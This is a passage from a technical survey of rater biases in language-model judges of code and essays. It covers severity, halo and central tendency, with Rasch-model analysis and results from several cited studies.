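The newer models are much less strict, and a good part of their remaining apparent strictness was correct rejection of faulty code. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low because the search concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected. Asking for explanations and fixes still makes judges stricter in every row. False acceptance fell only from 1.0% to 0.8% because it was already low.

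The longer prompt does give developers fixes that usually work when the program is buggy. When the judges rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. When they rejected a correct one, 28.9% of their fixes broke it or did not run. Letting the judge run code did not stop it from rejecting correct programs. A coding agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, tested on HumanEval, accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version, which does not test whether the original worked.

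Strictness of this kind also appears in hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed 12 models a correct and a buggy version of 114 circuit modules, one at a time. The modules were written in Verilog, a language for describing chips, and simulation confirmed the labels. Eleven of the 12 judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

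### Judges that accept wrong patches

Shen and colleagues found the opposite. They gave their 90 Django patches to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The last column below shows the share of accepted patches that would be wrong if 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong.

| Judge and effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden index | Wrong among accepted |
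|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 0.27 | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 0.47 | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 0.49 | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 0.29 | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 0.31 | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 0.42 | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 0.16 | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.16 | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 0.38 | 10.3% |

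These judges were much more lenient than those in the other studies, partly because the wrong patches they graded had all passed the benchmark's own tests. Such patches look right and are mostly right, whereas many of the buggy programs in the other studies fail on ordinary inputs. In Rasch terms, the patches have a higher quality θ, so a judge of the same severity will pass more of them. The prompt also encouraged leniency by telling the judges to fail a patch only for a functional problem that matters.

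The labels may explain the rest, and most of them come from the strengthened tests by Yu and colleagues. Their method has two safeguards against tests that are too strict. First, a model rewrites any test that depends on details of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message. Later, after a model has written altered versions of the fix, a majority of three model opinions determines whether each version is equivalent to the original. If an equivalent version fails a test, a model loosens that test.

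Two of the researchers read 100 agent patches that the finished tests rejected, and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. The share of rejected patches falls from 19.78% to 15.2% when the 53 tasks whose tests needed repair by hand are left out, so the finding that many passing patches are wrong doesn't depend only on those tasks.

Still, a test can check something real that the issue never asked for. As the first section explained, a model coder found no request for the tested behaviour in the issues for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of these 32, 7 of the 14 where the coder was unsure, and only 1 of the 6 where the issue clearly required the behaviour. Dropping the 32 lowers its false acceptance rate from 45% to 35%. Counting them as correct patches also raises its false rejection rate from 6% to 25%, because it rejected 15 of them. The judge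 then looks slightly lenient rather than very lenient.

The reviews suggest that many of these acceptances reflect leniency rather than a failure to detect the defect. Across all nine settings, the judges accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A stricter judge would have failed these patches on the same observation. Whether it should have depends on what the issue required, so the answer again depends on whether the labels are correct.

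Tests, like any other rater, have a severity. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents separate correct patches from wrong ones. The set that caught the most wrong patches, 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an automated process loosened model-written tests on 30 tasks. For patches by one coding agent, the false rejection rate fell from 68.0% to 34.0%, and the false acceptance rate rose by 16.2 points. A judge would have looked far more lenient when measured against the original tests than against the loosened ones.

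### Severity and discrimination

A judge with a high false rejection rate could be too strict, or it could be bad at telling correct patches from wrong ones. With reference labels, we can separate the two by comparing the log-odds that the judge passes a correct patch with the log-odds that it passes a wrong one. Raising severity by one logit lowers both by one logit, so the difference between them, which is the judge's discrimination, stays the same. Signal detection theory uses a normal curve instead of logits, and its terms for severity and discrimination are criterion and sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines criterion and sensitivity for models that oversee other models' work.

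Between the shortest and longest prompts, GPT-4o's results on HumanEval changed almost entirely in severity. With the shortest prompt, it passed 121 correct programs and rejected 43, a log-odds of 1.03. With the longest, it passed 44 and rejected 120, a log-odds of −1.00, so it became about 2 logits stricter on correct code. On buggy code, it passed 4 of 164 programs with the shortest prompt, a log-odds of −3.69. If it became 2 logits stricter there too, it should pass about 0.5 of the 164 with the longest prompt, and it passed none. The longer prompt apparently made the model stricter without improving its ability to tell good code from bad. The tradeoff was very bad, since the model rejected 77 more correct programs to catch 4 more buggy ones.

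The same calculation distinguishes two poor judges in Mahmud's study:

| | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden index | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 | 3.7 logits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.33 | 1.4 logits |

GPT-4.1 and Llama have similar Youden indices, but GPT-4.1 discriminates far better and loses that advantage by being too strict. If it were 2 logits more lenient and nothing else changed, it would accept 12% of the buggy modules and reject 16% of the correct ones, raising its index to 0.72. Changing Llama's severity would barely improve its index, because its threshold is already close to optimal. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is rough because it rests on only two accepted bugs.

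Mahmud's standard format put the verdict before the reason. Asking GPT-4.1 to work through the circuit before giving a verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. The imagined 2-logit shift would give the same accuracy, although the prompt may also have improved discrimination. An instruction to reason step by step did not help when the verdict still came first. Taking the majority of five answers, which reduces random error but not severity, did not help either, because the five were identical for 93% to 94% of modules.

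On the Django patches, Haiku became stricter when going from low to medium effort, and a better judge when going from medium to high. In the first step, it caught 8 more wrong patches but rejected 5 more correct ones, so the Youden index stayed at 0.16. In the second, it caught 7 more wrong patches and rejected 3 fewer correct ones, which lowered both error rates and raised the index to 0.38. There were only 35 correct patches, so a few different verdicts would change these results. For Opus, nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

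### How many accepted patches are wrong

What a team ultimately cares about is the code that gets merged. If w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − r))

Shen and colleagues use a w of 16.7%, which is the share of Django patches passing the benchmark's tests that fail the strengthened ones. At that rate, 167 out of 1,000 passing patches are wrong and 833 are correct. Opus at high effort, the best setting in the study, accepts about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones. Wrong patches then make up 8.8% of the 861 accepted, roughly half the 16.7% without a judge. Haiku at low effort lowers the share only to 14.3%.

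Severity does harm when a judge rejects correct patches. If most incoming patches are correct, even a modest false rejection rate produces many false alarms. Opus at high effort rejects 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistakes. Haiku at medium effort rejects 61 wrong patches and 167 correct ones, so nearly three quarters are mistakes. A developer who gets rejections like these will soon ignore them.

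These results depend heavily on w. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of those that Opus accepts at high effort would be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's false acceptance rate can also depend on which coding agent wrote the patches. And if the strengthened tests reject some correct patches, both w and the false acceptance rate are overestimates.

### Does severity belong to the judge?

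The Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, which seems to describe model judges reasonably well when the prompt and the kind of work are fixed. In Sunkavalli's ENEM data, differences in overall severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and changes in a judge's severity from one essay topic to another for only 1.0%. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Opus reviewed 20 Django patches twice at high effort and gave each patch the same verdict both times.

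Severity is much less stable when the prompt changes. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores (roughly 140 points), in different directions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), where four models judged whether behaviour was safe, switching from strict to lenient rubric wording changed 32.0% to 70.5% of verdicts, almost always towards leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that a long, detailed prompt cut its measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed above 92% for all 60 designs tested.

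A new version of a model can differ from the old one as much as a new rater would. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions, and severity differed within every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. A team that upgrades its judge without checking for a change in severity could mistake it for a change in the quality of its code.

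The effect of the task is harder to isolate. Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of correct Verilog modules and, when asked for explanations and fixes, 18.6% of the correct programs in Farrag's audited set. On Django patches, it rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones, depending on effort, and accepted more than half of the wrong ones. These studies have the unconnected design described in the previous section, with no graded code in common, and they also differ in prompts, labels and the difficulty of the bugs. They therefore can't establish that Haiku is strict with short programs and lenient with patches. Sunkavalli's comparison of the Portuguese and English essays flagged 5 of 11 judges as changing in severity, but there too the language, rubric and human graders all changed at once.

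I would therefore not speak of "the severity of Haiku 5.5" at all.

A severity estimate from a Rasch analysis applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of code used in that analysis. A team should treat Haiku with a verdict-only prompt and Haiku with an explain-and-fix prompt as two raters, and should estimate severity again whenever it changes the judge model, the prompt or the kind of code.

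## Halo: one impression spreading across separate criteria

Halo occurs when a rater's score on one criterion influences the scores on others, so that a high score on one leads to high scores on others that the work has not earned. It differs from severity, which shifts all of a rater's scores in one direction. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term in *A constant error in psychological ratings* (1920), and W. H. Cooper wrote about it in *Ubiquitous halo* (1981).

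*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three ways halo can arise in a human rater. The rater may form a general impression and let it guide every score. One striking feature, such as neat handwriting in an essay or thorough-looking comments in a patch, may dominate. Or the rater may not properly understand how the criteria differ. In each case, a rubric with five criteria yields fewer than five separate pieces of information.

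### True and illusory halo

Suppose a judge scores 200 patches from 1 to 5 on correctness, readability and security, and the three scores rise and fall together. Part of this correlation may be real, because a careful programmer probably checks unusual inputs, chooses clear names and handles passwords safely. Researchers call the real part true halo and any correlation the rater adds illusory halo.

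The PostgreSQL patch from the first section could be tidy and still fail when the password is a number. A judge might give such a patch a 5 for both readability and correctness because it looks like good work, which is illusory halo, or because the judge didn't check for numeric passwords and missed the bug. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred for this one patch.

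There may not be much true halo in code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, cites a correlation of only 0.075 between correctness and structural quality on a set of C# tasks. It also cites evidence that techniques for making code more secure often make it work less well, which would lower the correlation between correctness and security. If so, a strong correlation between a judge's scores on these criteria is reason to suspect bias. But automatic measures of code structure capture readability poorly, and noise in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.075.

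Model judges are not good at rating readability either. On one benchmark in the same review, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. A general impression of the code could therefore determine much of the readability score.

### Correlations between the scores

The simplest way to look for halo is to correlate the scores on each pair of criteria and average the correlations. Another is to measure how much each work's scores vary across the criteria, since a rater with halo gives more similar scores. Both methods count all similarity as halo, so they work only if there is no true halo (real correlation between the qualities being scored) or if its size is known.

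Model judges look bad on these measures. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain a set of correlations, to GPT-4o's scores for chatbot answers. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on the same hidden variable, while conciseness and safety were largely separate from it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found rubric criteria whose scores had correlations above 0.93. They argue that benchmarks scored by model judges can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. Correlations this high make it hard to believe that the judges scored the criteria separately. But a better chatbot probably writes answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, so some of the correlation is true halo.

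Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how little we can learn about a judge from such figures. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, and so knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each point was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how well the items on a checklist agree. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

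The judge's errors had a pattern much like halo. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the actual errors clustered within questions and answers, which made the ten verdicts on an answer more alike and raised KR-20 again. Zhu could discover this only by comparing the judge's verdicts with the true ones.

A team grading code could similarly use expert scores on each criterion, and suspect halo if the judge's scores correlate more strongly across criteria than the experts' do. Eckes and Jin point out that the experts' scores may also contain halo.

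### Correlations between the residuals

The many-facet Rasch model can remove some of the true halo, because its residuals leave out whatever a patch's overall quality explains. If a judge scores some patches higher than predicted on both readability and correctness, and others lower than predicted on both, its residuals on the two criteria correlate. The judge's residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria.

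This method works only if a single quality explains the true similarity between criteria. Readability and maintainability probably have more in common with each other than with security, so their residuals could correlate even for a perfect judge. The method can also count correct scores as halo. If a judge finds a serious bug that the others missed, it may rightly lower its scores for both correctness and security, which makes both residuals negative. And if neat code raises every judge's scores across the criteria, the shared halo raises the patch's estimated quality and doesn't appear in the residuals.

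Fit statistics are even harder to interpret because halo can move them in either direction. Eckes and Jin explain that if all criteria are about equally difficult, a rater with halo gives scores that are more regular than the model predicts, and infit and outfit fall below 1. If the criteria differ a lot in difficulty, the model predicts uneven scores, so the rater's similar scores fit poorly and the statistics rise above 1.

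Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders used residual correlations, and its main comparison reversed when the method changed. On the Portuguese essays, the 12 judges had an average residual halo of .26. The Claude models ranged from .15 to .22 and the others from .16 to .49. These essays had no comparable panel of human raters, so the registered analysis compared the judges with people who had graded two sets of English essays. Those people had a residual halo between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, with an average of .148. The judges exceeded this average by slightly more than the .10 threshold Sunkavalli had set.

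Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and fitted one model to all the scores:

| Residual halo | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Essay set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

The human raters now showed more halo than most of the judges. Their scores had not changed, but their residual halo had risen from .00–.26 to .36–.59.

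The likely reason is how the model estimates quality. With only two raters, an essay's estimated quality lies between their two opinions, so it reflects much of each rater's overall view of the essay. Eleven judges pull the estimate towards their own view. Any overall disagreement between a person and the judges then appears in that person's residuals on every trait and looks like halo, so a residual halo of .26 is hard to interpret without knowing who else was on the panel. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the people, who were heavily outnumbered. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was planned only after the first result was known.

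### A model with two kinds of rater

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater’s illusory halo effects*, tried to separate true from illusory halo using nothing but the scores. Their model sorts raters into two classes. In the notation used here, it is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − (1 − xⱼ)(δᵢ + τᵢₖ) − xⱼ(δ* + τ*ₖ) − αⱼ

For a normal rater, xⱼ is 0, which gives the many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each criterion. For a halo rater, xⱼ is 1, and one general criterion with difficulty δ* and thresholds τ*ₖ replaces the individual criteria. The difficulties of the real criteria average zero, so δ* is also zero.

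Take a patch with a quality of 0.5 logits, two raters with severity 0, and pass/fail verdicts on three criteria with invented difficulties:

| Criterion | Difficulty | Normal rater passes | Halo rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | −1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Security | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

If a rater passes this patch on readability and correctness but fails it on security, the normal class is more likely to produce that result, with a probability of 0.40 compared with 0.15 for the halo class. If the rater passes it on all three, the halo class is more likely to produce the result, with a probability of 0.24 compared with 0.15. The program combines this evidence across many patches and reports the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class. In Jin and Chiu's simulations, it classified more than 99% of raters correctly.

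The results were less clear on real data. Eckes and Jin applied the model to two German writing exams. In the first, the exam with 18 raters discussed earlier, only one rater was more likely than not to belong to the halo class, with a probability of 74%. In the second, which had 12 raters and nine criteria, three raters had probabilities of at least 95%. But the new model fit neither exam better than the standard one, and switching to it moved examinees by only about one rank on average. Eckes and Jin suggest that the model may have missed some halo because the raters had graded only about 30 essays each and many of the criteria were similar in difficulty. When all criteria are equally difficult, a normal rater and a halo rater behave identically.

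The statistical model flags raters whose scores ignore differences in difficulty between criteria, but a judge can show halo without ignoring those differences. For example, a judge might always be tougher on security than on readability, but raise both scores when the code looks professional. Its scores still reflect the difficulty of each criterion, so the statistical model would probably classify it as normal. A team with model judges could easily collect more scores, and could choose criteria that differ more in difficulty, but this judge would probably still be missed. If every judge on the panel scores all the criteria about the same, the statistical model will treat the criteria as equally difficult and the halo as true halo, meaning a real similarity in the code's quality across criteria.

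*Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the time human raters spend on each rating as another source of evidence about halo. The closest equivalent for a model judge might be how much reasoning it writes before giving a score.

### One call per criterion

An exam board can reduce halo by having a different person score each criterion, but this takes many more raters. With a model judge, a team can make a separate call for each criterion, so that the judge never sees its other scores. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of model judges in software engineering, describes a framework called AIME that assigns correctness, readability and running speed to separate model evaluators. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, every criterion added to a rubric creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another, which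 is a reason to score them separately.

Sunkavalli tested this remedy with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Portuguese essays. Scoring each of the five criteria in its own call lowered the median residual halo from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

To see what this could be worth, suppose that the residual correlation is entirely error. If the errors on *I* criteria have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging the scores removes only as much error as averaging

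I / (1 + (I − 1)ρ)

independent scores would. For five criteria, this is 2.2 at a correlation of .31 and 3.0 at .16. The real benefit may be smaller. Each separate call has its own random variation, and adding unrelated noise to the scores also lowers their correlation, without making any of them more accurate.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured accuracy directly. Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made 5,003 judgments on nine sets of human-graded work, none of them a code benchmark. They judged first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric at once. Of the 27 differences in accuracy, 16 were too small to matter by the researchers' standard, 7 were inconclusive and 4 were statistically significant, with two favouring each method. After correction for the number of comparisons,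 only the two favouring the whole rubric remained significant. These were gains of about 6 points for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners. Both judges had been much too strict on these essays and were less so when they saw the whole rubric, so the gains probably have more to do with severity than with halo.

Separate calls did change individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the judgments when it used separate calls, compared with 14% when the researchers repeated a sample of the whole-rubric calls. DeepSeek and Gemini showed the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, so their data can't show whether the changed verdicts were less alike across criteria. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 23% to 82% more.

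A team that shows developers the score on each criterion has good reason to pay for a separate call per criterion. If the team uses only the total score, there is little evidence so far that separate calls will make it more accurate. Separate calls also leave one source of halo in place. The judge still reads the whole patch every time, so if neat code makes a good impression, that impression can affect the correctness call as well as the readability call.

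### Changing one quality of the code at a time

All the methods so far estimate halo from scores of finished work. With code, a team can run an experiment instead. It is hard to make an essay less organised without affecting its other qualities, but a programmer can make a patch less readable and use tests to check that it still behaves the same way. A programmer can also break a patch while barely changing how it reads. For example, removing the conversion to text from a correct PostgreSQL patch makes it fail for numeric passwords.

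| Edit | Readability score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace clear names with x1, x2 and x3 | should fall | should stay the same |
| Remove the conversion to text | should stay the same | should fall |

The judge scores both versions in separate sessions, and any consistent change in a score that should stay the same is evidence of halo. Suppose the first edit lowers the average readability score from 4 to 2 and the average correctness score from 4 to 3.4. The correctness score then falls by 0.3 points for each one-point drop in readability. If the change in correctness scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across patches, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.08, enough to detect an average shift of about 0.2 points. The tests supply the labels, so no expert grading is needed.

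Bad names may also lower correctness scores without halo, because they make code harder to follow and give the judge a legitimate reason to be less sure that it is correct. Making the same edit to wrong patches helps to separate this confusion from halo. Halo should lower the scores of both correct and wrong patches, while confusion should lower the scores of correct patches and raise those of wrong ones, because the judge can no longer tell them apart.

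*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes the same two requirements for model judges in general. A verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and change when an edit alters that quality. A judge needs to pass both tests, because one that gives every patch a 3 will never react to style but will also miss real changes in quality.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) made both kinds of edit to programs from a coding contest. Claude reacted to 1 of 129 edits that didn't change the program's behaviour, while DeepSeek reacted to 27 of 180. When the edit swapped an integer type for a smaller one, a real but subtle defect, Gemini's score fell about half as far as the other judges' scores. DeepSeek's reactions to harmless edits are consistent with halo, but they could also be mistakes about what the code does. Distinguishing the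 two would require readability scores from before and after each edit.

In *The effort halo*, published on its website, Faros AI, which sells software for evaluating coding models, examined the rubric judge in its own product. It compared the judge's scores for patches that failed all of a task's tests. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, these failed patches averaged 0.86 out of 1 for a model that solved 16% of the tasks, higher than for a model that solved 33%. Scores also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another.

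Faros AI attributes these gaps to coding style, but patches that fail every test can range from nearly right to unrelated to the task, and a different harness can change how close a model gets. Some of the tests may also be faulty, as OpenAI found for SWE-Bench Pro. Faros AI checked for near misses that failed for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import, and found that they made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified. That check would not catch most other near misses.

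An experiment by Faros AI counts against a simple halo. The company added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches without changing the faulty logic. The judge's scores fell by 0.05 on average, although they should have risen if signs of effort were inflating them. They fell most on criteria about keeping the change within the scope of the task, which the additions had made worse. Faros AI concludes that the judge must be responding to something deeper in how the code is organised, but it reached this explanation by ruling out others. Testing it would mean rewriting one agent's failed patches in another agent's style, with the same faults left in, and scoring each criterion before and after.

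## Central tendency and the use of the rating scale

Central tendency is the overuse of the middle of a rating scale. Its opposite, extremity, is the overuse of both ends. Range restriction is the broader term for scores that cluster in any narrow part of the scale, including the top or the bottom. Each of these patterns is a bias only if the quality of the work doesn't explain it. If a coding agent's patches are all mediocre, a judge that gives each one a 3 out of 5 is scoring them correctly.

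A rater can favor or avoid the middle of the scale without being severe or lenient on average. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same average, 0.511 and 0.515, but GPT-4o gave half marks to 17% of the answers and GPT-4o mini to 51%. If half marks are enough to pass, 60% of the answers pass with GPT-4o and 77% with GPT-4o mini. If only full marks count, 42% and 26% pass. The pass mark therefore determines which of the two is more lenient. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* reports a similar problem with human raters. Differences in severity at particular thresholds changed pass/fail decisions, and a statistical model that left them out also misestimated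 the raters' overall severity.

### What wide thresholds do to a score

In a Rasch model, central tendency appears as widely spaced thresholds. In the table, a judge of severity 0 scores the patch from the earlier example, which has a quality of 0.5 logits, on a scale from 0 to 4. The middle row uses the thresholds from that example, the row above halves them, and the row below doubles them.

| Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected score |
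|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 2.65 |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.46 |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 2.25 |

With the widest thresholds, the patch gets a 2 more than half the time and almost never a 4. Its expected score changes little because the patch is close to average, but the scores of very good and very bad work change more. The expected scores of an excellent patch at 2 logits and a poor one at −2 are 3.0 points apart with the original thresholds and 2.0 with the widest.

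### Detecting a central rater

The indirect approach is to fit a model that estimates only severity and then look for signs of centrality in what it leaves unexplained. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, compared four such signs:

- Infit well below 1.
- A negative correlation between a rater's residuals and the expected scores. A central rater scores excellent work lower than expected and poor work higher.
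- A large standard deviation among the rater's own thresholds, from a model that gives each rater a separate set.
- A small standard deviation among the rater's raw scores, which takes no model at all.

In their simulation of 25 raters with known centrality, all four signs worked well when the criteria were similar in difficulty. But when half the criteria were very easy and half very hard, infit reversed, and more central raters tended to have higher values. The most central rater's average infit rose from 0.90 when the difficulties were −1 and 1 to 1.45 when they were −2 and 2. As with halo, similar scores fit poorly when the model predicts uneven ones. Code rubrics may well mix easy and hard criteria in this way. The other three signs still correlated with true centrality at 0.93 or higher in absolute value.

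The direct approach estimates severity and centrality together, using a model that Jin and Wang proposed in 2018. In its simpler form, it is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − ωⱼτₖ

where ωⱼ is the centrality of rater j. A value of 1 leaves the shared thresholds alone, 2 turns the middle row of the table into the bottom row, and 0.5 turns it into the top row. Unlike the indirect signs, this model also corrects the estimated quality of the work. In two language exams that Jin and Eckes cite, the correction moved examinees by an average of about five ranks in writing and three in speaking.

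Doubling every rater's ω and halving every threshold gives the same predictions, so ω, like severity, is relative to the panel. If every judge avoids the ends of the scale, that pattern becomes the model's baseline. A team can detect this shared tendency only with patches of known quality.

I would first check model judges by comparing the standard deviations of their raw scores. The main weakness of this measure with human raters is that each may have graded different work, but this isn't a problem when every judge grades the same patches. In Jukiewicz's data, the standard deviation was 0.455 for GPT-4o and 0.350 for GPT-4o mini. A very severe judge can also have a small standard deviation because most of its scores are near the bottom of the scale, so the comparison works best between judges with similar averages.

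### Low discrimination and regression to the mean

A judge that responds weakly to quality also gives good patches lower scores, and bad patches higher scores, than an ordinary judge does on average. The table compares an ordinary judge with one whose thresholds are twice as far apart and one whose discrimination, φ in Uto and Ueno's model, is 0.5.

| Judge | Average score at −2 logits | Average score at 2 logits | Standard deviation at 0 logits |
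|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52 | 3.48 | 0.96 |
| Central | 1.02 | 2.98 | 0.71 |
| Low discrimination | 0.84 | 3.16 | 1.17 |

The last two judges have similar averages but differ in the last column, which shows how much scores vary among patches of the same, average quality. The central judge gives most of these patches a 2, while the other judge's scores for them are scattered across the scale. Stretching the central judge's scores would recover much of the difference between good and bad patches, but doing the same for the other judge would also magnify its errors.

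Regression to the mean can make even a perfect judge appear to show central tendency. Suppose people grade a set of patches with some random error. The patches with the highest human scores will include some that were overrated by chance, so their true quality will be, on average, a little lower than those scores suggest. A judge that scores them correctly will seem too harsh on the best patches and, for the same reason, too generous to the worst.

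It is hard to tell whether Sunkavalli's results for the Portuguese essays show central tendency. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. After correcting for the panel's average severity of 88 points, the judges scored the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the strongest fifth probably averaged about 250 points above the mean. A judge with the same spread of scores and the typical correlation of .52 with the human scores would place those essays only about 130 points above its own mean, or 120 points too low. By this rough calculation, most of the compression would appear even if the judges had no central tendency.

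Sunkavalli then ran a better test on the English essays, which had two human graders. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first grader's scores and compared the judges' scores with the second grader's. The first grader's random errors shouldn't recur in the second grader's scores, so regression to the mean cannot create the pattern. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still became harsher as quality rose. The effect was absent on a third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Where the compression is real, subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can't remove it. That requires a method that also changes their spread, such as linear or equipercentile equating. The test does not show whether wide thresholds or low discrimination caused the compression.

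### How judges of code spread their scores

Most reports of central tendency in models come from tasks other than grading code. *MAGIC* (2025) describes model-assigned essay scores that stay near the mean, while human scores cover the full range. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Qwen's ratings of videos clustered around the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for people. Giving Qwen examples or asking it to reason first reduced the clustering but did not remove it. Gemini's main bias on the same task was to rate everything too low.

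The bias in the best evidence on code looks more like Gemini's. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) damaged working programs in controlled ways to create 1,962 programs with true scores spread almost evenly from 0 to 5. A 5 is ready for use, a 4 works but needs a small clean-up, a 3 works but needs a large clean-up, a 2 needs a small repair, a 1 needs a large repair, and a 0 is not worth repairing. The true scores average about 2.45, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each tested with three grading methods, gave average scores between 1.16 and 1.96.

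The same data can show whether the judges avoided the ends of the scale. Wang and colleagues report the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn the judge's distribution into the true one. If a judge pulled low scores up and high scores down, this distance would exceed the difference between the averages, where opposite movements cancel. For five of the six combinations of model and method, the two numbers differ by at most 0.001. These judges therefore gave the bottom score at least as often as it occurred in the true scores, whereas central tendency would have made that score rarer. Only DeepSeek with the simplest method showed some movement in both directions.

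Other studies of code also give little support to a universal central tendency. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), the judges that agreed best with people on a 1-to-5 scale also had score distributions much like the human one. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found the opposite of compression when a judge rated the readability of code reconstructed from finished programs, before and after a model cleaned it up. The clean-up raised the judge's score for clear structure by 1.35 points and a human rater's by only 0.60. There was only one human rater, so it isn't certain which of the two was wrong.

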